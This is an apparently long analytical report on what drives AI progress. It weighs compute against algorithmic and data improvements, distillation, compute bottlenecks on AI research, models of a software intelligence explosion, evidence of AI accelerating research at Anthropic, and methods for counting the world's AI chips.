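| 10-fold | 45-fold | 60% |
| 20-fold | 90-fold | 67% |

By this test, compute contributes more than software only if software progress is slower than 4.5-fold a year. Every range in the table of estimates includes 4.5, so these studies can't settle the scaling claim. But they rule out the view that methods have hardly mattered, unless Whitfill's rough correction is about right.

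The balance between compute and algorithms may also have changed. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that better algorithms had mattered less than more compute over the previous decade. His more recent guess, that software improves 10-fold a year, would put software ahead.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

The calculation assumes that an efficiency gain is the same size at every scale, so a method that cuts the compute needed for a small training run to a third would do the same for a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues, based mainly at MIT, tested this assumption experimentally.

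The researchers started with transformers of 3.6 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements were small. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which is part of the arithmetic inside each unit, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Changes to how fast the model learns at each stage of training made less than a 5% difference.

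The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four components gave a combined gain of 3.4-fold, but when the researchers replaced all four at once, they measured only 1.3-fold. They compared this to a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Even with improvements from other studies included, they could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

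Most of what was missing seems to come from the switch to transformers. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can look directly at any earlier token in the passage. The researchers trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16.

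The advantage grows because the two loss curves have different slopes. Excluding the loss that no model can avoid, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 and the LSTM's in proportion to *C*^−0.067. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

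The other scale-dependent improvement was the move from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues extended both improvements to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for a leading model of 2025, and calculated a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold over LSTMs. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 846, and Chinchilla's advice contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain on a log scale.

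The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend to at least two million times more compute than any of those runs used. A revision of the paper cut the total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. In the same revision, making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if both curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The exact totals are therefore not very reliable, but the experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

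*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much software would have improved without bigger computers. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, so almost half of the apparent software progress, on a log scale, depended on the growth in compute. The true share may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that puts this gain at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size, but both find that the gain grows with scale.

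A developer who kept using the same transformer design and only bought more chips would appear to make software progress of about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but none compared with an ordinary transformer. Extrapolating a past rate of software progress is therefore risky, because the developer's future gains depend on new methods or more compute, not on their existing lead over LSTMs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms add ability only up to a limit set by training compute. Real methods are probably less extreme, since the transformer was already several times better at tiny scales. But if much of software progress works this way, part of the 42% or 60% can't be credited to compute or methods alone. This supports the scaling claim, because some gains that seemed to be an alternative to more compute also required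 it. It also means that someone who had bought today's computers and kept using LSTMs would have wasted most of the money. How much better methods depend on compute also matters for whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.

### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, which some researchers think matter most. Beren Millidge made an early case for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but they now select and rewrite text, add synthetic examples, and choose the mix to suit the tasks they want the model to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

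In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han directly compared the gains from better data and better model recipes. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave the same improvement as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

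Those two figures multiply to 44-fold, but upgrading both together gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains overlap, as they did for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The combined rate is about half of Ho's 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year, though it leaves out synthetic data, newly collected data and most of what happens after the first stage of training.

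The two experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Patel and Han could not have detected the gain from replacing LSTMs, because their oldest recipe was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiment could not measure gains from better text. It is quite possible that the switch from LSTMs to transformers supplied most of the progress before 2019 and that better data supplied most of it afterwards.

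Data quality may matter less in the largest models. Small models have limited capacity, so junk in their training text hurts them more than it hurts large ones. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped at small scale but was unnecessary with enough compute. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing model design. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.

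Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent methods are both important, but that neither fully explains the speed of progress. Models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. Data can explain this more easily than methods that need more compute to work well.

### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

GPT-5 is a well-known example of a better model made with less training compute. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to be useful, for example by answering questions and solving problems. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems where a computer can check the result.

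Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this figure is rough and varies between benchmarks. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance. OpenAI could therefore use a smaller model and still beat GPT-4.5 at many tasks, including coding.

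The change also appears in broader measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. From April 2024, that score rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

So a larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. But OpenAI's later gains still came partly from more compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. The gains over 18 months came from post-training, which included a steep increase in compute for reinforcement learning. Extra compute was unusually valuable at this stage because so little had been used there before.

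Savings of that kind don't last, because post-training is growing quickly. By one estimate, developers are increasing their post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training spending becomes $200 million in eight months, as much as GPT-4.5's pre-training cost. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for this reason. They also thought that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included.

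The gains from reasoning training may depend on scale. Reinforcement learning builds on a model's successes, so the model must already be able to solve some problems, and very small models rarely can. Forethought considers it likely that the gains grow with scale but found no conclusive evidence. If the gains do grow with scale, OpenAI could make GPT-5 cheaply only because earlier spending had already produced a good enough model to start from.

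### Chinese models and the compute gap

Chinese developers offer another check, because they have much less compute than the leading American companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of only seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

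Some of the individual models show the contrast more clearly:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking took only a fifth as much compute as GPT-4, so it was more than two and a half years behind in compute. It was about seven months behind in score, compared with o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but GPT-4's is better established, and that comparison is enough to show that software had improved a great deal.

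It doesn't follow that Chinese developers have better software than American ones. Suppose both have equally good software at any given time, and both increase their effective compute at the same rate. The one with less compute then trails by

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

For a tenfold gap, this gives a lag of about 11 months if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and a little over seven months if it grows 45-fold. If software never improved and compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the lag would be 18 months. The actual lag is therefore close to what one would expect if Chinese developers had roughly American software and a tenth of the compute. On this reading, the lag is evidence that compute still matters, but it is short enough to suggest that software improves and spreads quickly.

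More recent figures support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026.

### How distillation confuses the comparison

Software can spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Developers can also train a weaker model on worked answers from someone else's stronger, more expensive model, a practice loosely called distillation.

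Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from and took about 3% as much compute to train, but that is an unusually favourable case. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. The savings are much larger on narrow tests, so a distilled model can look better on benchmarks than it is in general use.

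Distillation also loses more performance as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, distilled its R1 reasoning model into several smaller ones. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. The students scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American federal agencies have made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, though analysts thought the companies' progress had other explanations too. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that Chinese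 organisations are using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

Software progress is hard to measure when one model (the student) is trained on the answers of another (the teacher). If training the student takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the teacher took 6 × 10^25, researchers usually record only the smaller number, which makes the student's software appear very efficient. Adding the teacher's compute would make the total 16 times larger, but counting all of it toward one student would be unfair if the teacher has many students and millions of paying users, and no figure in between is obviously correct.

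American models have the same problem. OpenAI may have used larger models to write training data for smaller ones, and Ho thinks there is some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the rapid software progress, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and other studies still find rapid progress after trying to exclude distilled models. But they can exclude only the models known to be distilled.

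Distillation also makes the Chinese case weaker evidence that developers can do without compute. A student model can catch up with its teacher using little compute, but someone has to train the better teacher first. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and model outputs. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, better methods would have replaced a good deal of compute. If the models' progress slowed too, much of their apparent efficiency would have come from American computers.

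## Testing whether AI research itself is short of compute

Researchers find better methods by thinking of ideas and then testing them on computers. According to the research bottleneck claim, testing limits their progress, so more compute would speed it up. The claim matters more now that AI systems do research too. A company can multiply its research labour by running more copies of a model, but if all the copies have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas, most of the extra labour is wasted.

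### Why small experiments can mislead

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a language model will help, so researchers train one model with the change and another without it. A single comparison is often not enough, because two runs of the same program give slightly different scores. If the change's benefit is half the size of the usual variation between runs, researchers need about 32 runs of each version to be reasonably confident that the benefit is real.

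Researchers limit the compute this takes by using models much smaller than the one they plan to release. But results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Kaplan's advice to build huge models and train them on little text was wrong partly because he had tested small ones, and the transformer's advantage over older networks appears much weaker at small scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. They found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and check, and couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions.

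If useful experiments have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, a company can run fewer of them on the same chips as its models grow. A company whose research compute is a third of the compute for its largest training run can run about 33 experiments at a hundredth of that run's size, or 333 at a thousandth. If it doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest run, those numbers stay the same.

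### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. Suppose that research depends equally on compute (*C*) and labour (*L*), and that both start at 1. The pace of progress, compared with today's, is then

pace = [½ *C*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this formula doesn't work, and the pace is the square root of *C* × *L* instead. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how fast progress can go.

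If a company increases its research labour 100-fold and adds no compute, the pace with an elasticity of 2 is (½ + ½ × 10)^2, or about 30 times today's. With an elasticity of 0.5, the pace is 1 / (½ + ½ × 0.01), or 1.98 times today's, and even unlimited labour would only double today's pace.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 times the pace | 30 times | No ceiling |
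| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 1.38 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Doubling the labour has almost the same effect in every row except the last, so a company that has only ever doubled its staff has learned very little about what 100 times as many researchers could do. The ceilings also depend on weighting compute and labour equally. If compute had a weight of a tenth instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2.

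Studies of other industries mostly find elasticities below 1. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would make research run out of compute fairly quickly. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI research, because the ratio of labour to capital in the underlying data typically varies only about twofold and the workers don't get any smarter. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one. Davidson also thinks that research has more ways round a shortage than a washing-machine factory does, because researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, or work on improvements that need few experiments.

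He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. The criticism of the manufacturing data is convincing, but the lower end of the range rests largely on his view that a ceiling below about 30 times today's pace is somewhat implausible. He formed that view by thinking about what a huge number of brilliant researchers could do and by asking people in the field. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

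### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Computation has become much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If compute is a good substitute for labour, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per researcher. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible,

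log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per person with an elasticity of 2.58, but only about 40% more with an elasticity of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In their baseline model, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training run, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without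 extra experiments.

The same data can support both answers because operations got cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If research depends on the number of operations, this suggests that companies bought more compute because its price fell. If it depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, it suggests that they spent more despite rising prices because they couldn't do without compute.

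Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline model were right, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed the estimate. This is only weak evidence against the baseline model because of how they measured research compute. They had no yearly figures, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels out, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers varied. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole decade, although that number is supposed to be an input.

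Their other checks mostly agree with the main results. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But calculating the price of compute differently reduces the baseline estimate to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. This makes little practical difference, because the ceiling at 0.89 with equal weights is still about 300 times today's pace. The gap between the two models matters far more than any of these checks.

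Which model is right depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that keep shrinking relative to the largest training run. If they can, cheap operations are what matter and the baseline model is closer to the truth. Forethought makes a good argument that they can: training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over ten years, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. However, some of the measured improvement came from the growth in compute, so algorithmic progress may have slowed more than the figures show.

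More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on models of a given ability, but it also makes its best model more capable, so the number of experiments the company can run on models nearly as capable as its best stays the same.

### The software intelligence explosion

The elasticity matters most for what happens when AI takes over most AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, the better software does more research, and progress speeds up without any new chips. This is a software intelligence explosion. Good ideas get harder to find, however, so the loop can also slow down. Which effect wins depends on the returns parameter, *r*:

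*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If software becomes three times as efficient in a year while research inputs grow 2.4-fold, *r* is log 3 / log 2.4, or about 1.25. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software then becomes 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as efficient.

The threshold for accelerating progress is *r* = 1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of the total research done so far takes twice as much new work as the last, but there are 2^*r* times as many researchers to do it, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1−*r*). At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until it meets some physical limit. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer, and progress slows.

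Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software improves. If research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, software progress of 10-fold a year gives an *r* of 2.6, but Whitfill's rough correction of that progress to 1.13-fold a year gives 0.14.

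Even a high *r* wouldn't be enough for an explosion if compute and labour were complements. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity of substitution is below 1, fixed compute limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion could then happen only if software improvements made further discoveries so much easier that a fixed human staff could also cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

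### What the 2026 models add

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) examines whether a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index leads to more than one further point. It assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so *r* is 1. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

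To see how close AI is to the threshold, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. In early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high, so AI was probably well short of the threshold on average. But the average could hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%.

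Tadepalli's model, from October, separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, and capability determines which research tasks they can do. In a simpler model, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his model, both kinds of progress have to be fast enough, because otherwise AI researchers have to wait for people to do the tasks they can't, or the company can't run enough of them.

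Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect how much published estimates vary. He also finds that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, and that knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty.

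Tadepalli says that his model leaves out experimental compute. It therefore shows whether AI could supply enough research labour, but not whether there would be enough chips to test the resulting ideas. If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate is right, the chance of an explosion is well below what his results suggest.

### Whether rising compute makes *r* look too high

Estimates of *r* come from years in which compute was growing quickly. Some methods work better at larger scale, so part of the measured software progress would disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the error is small. His argument uses invented numbers:

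1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new algorithms therefore look about three times as efficient.
3. The company then trains a small model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain without any growth in compute is 2.5 times.

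The difference is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. It would be much larger if the company measured a new method's benefit only after compute had grown a thousandfold. In another invented example, a method that saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would keep the error small.

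But even a small error may matter, because the estimates of *r* are so close to 1. Going from 3 to 2.5 reduces *r* by about a sixth, because *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain. Without Davidson's rounding in step 2, the reduction is nearly a quarter. A reduction of a sixth would lower Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. The numbers are invented and Tadepalli measures a slightly different kind of efficiency, so this doesn't show that an explosion is impossible.

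Davidson cites Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* among those suggesting that scale-dependent methods make an explosion less likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a possible reply. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

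Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, discussed this in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil himself said 10–20%. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that better AI could sustain the feedback loop through many orders of magnitude just by using a fixed pool of compute and data more efficiently. His median date for full automation is 2040.

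Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly after that. The two agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different. But Kokotajlo's case relies on the step from automation to acceleration, which has the weakest evidence. Automated research may not accelerate greatly if experiments still take as much compute as before.

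### Getting more from each experiment

Better choices of experiment can make up for a shortage of chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI makes these choices. They gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. A model scored 2 if it achieved in 20 hours what took the best expert 40.

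Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and there were at least two for each problem. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, and the model's cost $282. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year and carried over to real research, it would be like having 16 times as much time on the same chips, a much bigger gain than companies get from buying more chips.

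It may not carry over, though. The quality of the final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months, and that rate hasn't increased. Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final solutions by originality and found no genuinely new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real gain from random variation. In a smaller test on four of the problems, hiding the scoring method roughly halved the scores of the two models tested, though the drop was not statistically significant.

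The study also provides little evidence on whether small experiments are enough, which is the question that separates Whitfill and Wu's two models. Every experiment ran on a single chip and the final solution had to work only at that scale, so nobody had to predict what would happen in a training run a million times larger. The results are still good evidence that AI labour can save compute in small experiments.

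Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. They had Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results. It often predicted the results and listed reasons to abandon a run early. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% range for the efficiency figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

Spending more on AI labour seems to stop helping fairly soon in at least one kind of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests that the agents ran out of easy ideas rather than chips,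 which would also limit an intelligence explosion.

### What Anthropic's acceleration shows

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to a test inside a leading company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, staffing and compute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

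*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

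Suppose that extra labour alone made progress 1.9 times as fast, with compute for experiments unchanged and the two inputs equally important. By the elasticity formula, labour must have grown about 3.1-fold if the elasticity is 2, 3.6-fold if it is 1, and 19-fold if it is 0.5. If it is zero, no amount of labour would have been enough. METR's result is therefore evidence against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate, though weaker evidence if Anthropic also gave its researchers a lot more compute for experiments. We can't use the result to distinguish 0.5 from 2 without knowing how much useful labour AI added.

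Anthropic has a practical reason to separate the effects of labour and compute. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an earlier warning threshold by mid-July, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

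### The data that would settle it

Most of the missing evidence is inside the companies. A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for tests of this general kind in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They would be expensive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper version in which AI supplies the extra labour. Varying the labour 100-fold would be far more informative than doubling it, because the likely elasticities give very different results at that scale. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, though, and the likely elasticities give similar results for a doubling.

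Companies could also answer several narrower questions from records they may already keep:

- **How does research spending divide between staff, experiments and running AI researchers?** Yearly figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. No public data exist on the cost of running AI researchers, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
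- **How often does an idea that works in a small experiment also work in a full training run?** A high and stable success rate would support the baseline model. If the rate fell as training runs grew, it would support the near-zero estimate.
- **How much better are this year's algorithms with last year's compute?** Training a small model with the new algorithms, as in Davidson's example, would show how much software progress survives when compute stops growing.
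- **How much more research gets done with each new model?** Measured output would be better than surveys of staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic has already collected some data of this kind. It divided its model research into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals. The company told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to keep a new training method secret, but a much weaker one for withholding growth rates and spending shares, from which competitors would learn little about how to build a better model.

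## Counting the computers and finding who controls them

No government or company publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. Researchers estimate the number from evidence such as press releases, chip makers' revenue, electricity supplies and buildings surrounded by cooling fans. Each kind of evidence is incomplete, so estimates are most reliable when two or more kinds support them.

### Public rankings

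The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. To enter a machine, its operator runs LINPACK, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations, and submits the speed the machine reaches. The list therefore reports measured speeds instead of advertised ones, and it includes most of the large machines at Western national laboratories.

Most AI machines are missing, however. Entry is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues point out that MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, has the same weakness. A LINPACK run also occupies the whole computer for hours, usually after days of tuning. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, a machine with 200,000 of them forgoes $400,000 for every hour it spends on the test. A national laboratory may think the prestige is worth that, but a company with customers waiting has little reason to enter.

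LINPACK is also a poor measure of AI computing because it uses 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones. A chip can get better at one kind of calculation while getting worse at the other. Nvidia's B300 chip is about as fast as the B200 it replaced on 8-bit floating-point numbers, but more than 20 times slower on 64-bit ones. A company that upgraded its AI machine could fall in the ranking as a result.

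The Top500 ranking doesn't show which machines it omits, so researchers can find the gaps only by comparing it with another source. El Capitan, an American government machine, was at the top of the ranking in May 2025. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues found in *GPU Clusters* that it had less than a quarter of the AI performance of Colossus, which was not on the list.

### Lists of known sites

Pilz and his colleagues compiled their list of large AI machines by searching the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer", using a language model to pick out the machines mentioned in the articles they found, and adding entries from existing rankings. They then looked up each machine's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. To qualify, a machine had to stand on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its time. The list has 501 machines from 2019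 to early 2025 and 225 from earlier years.

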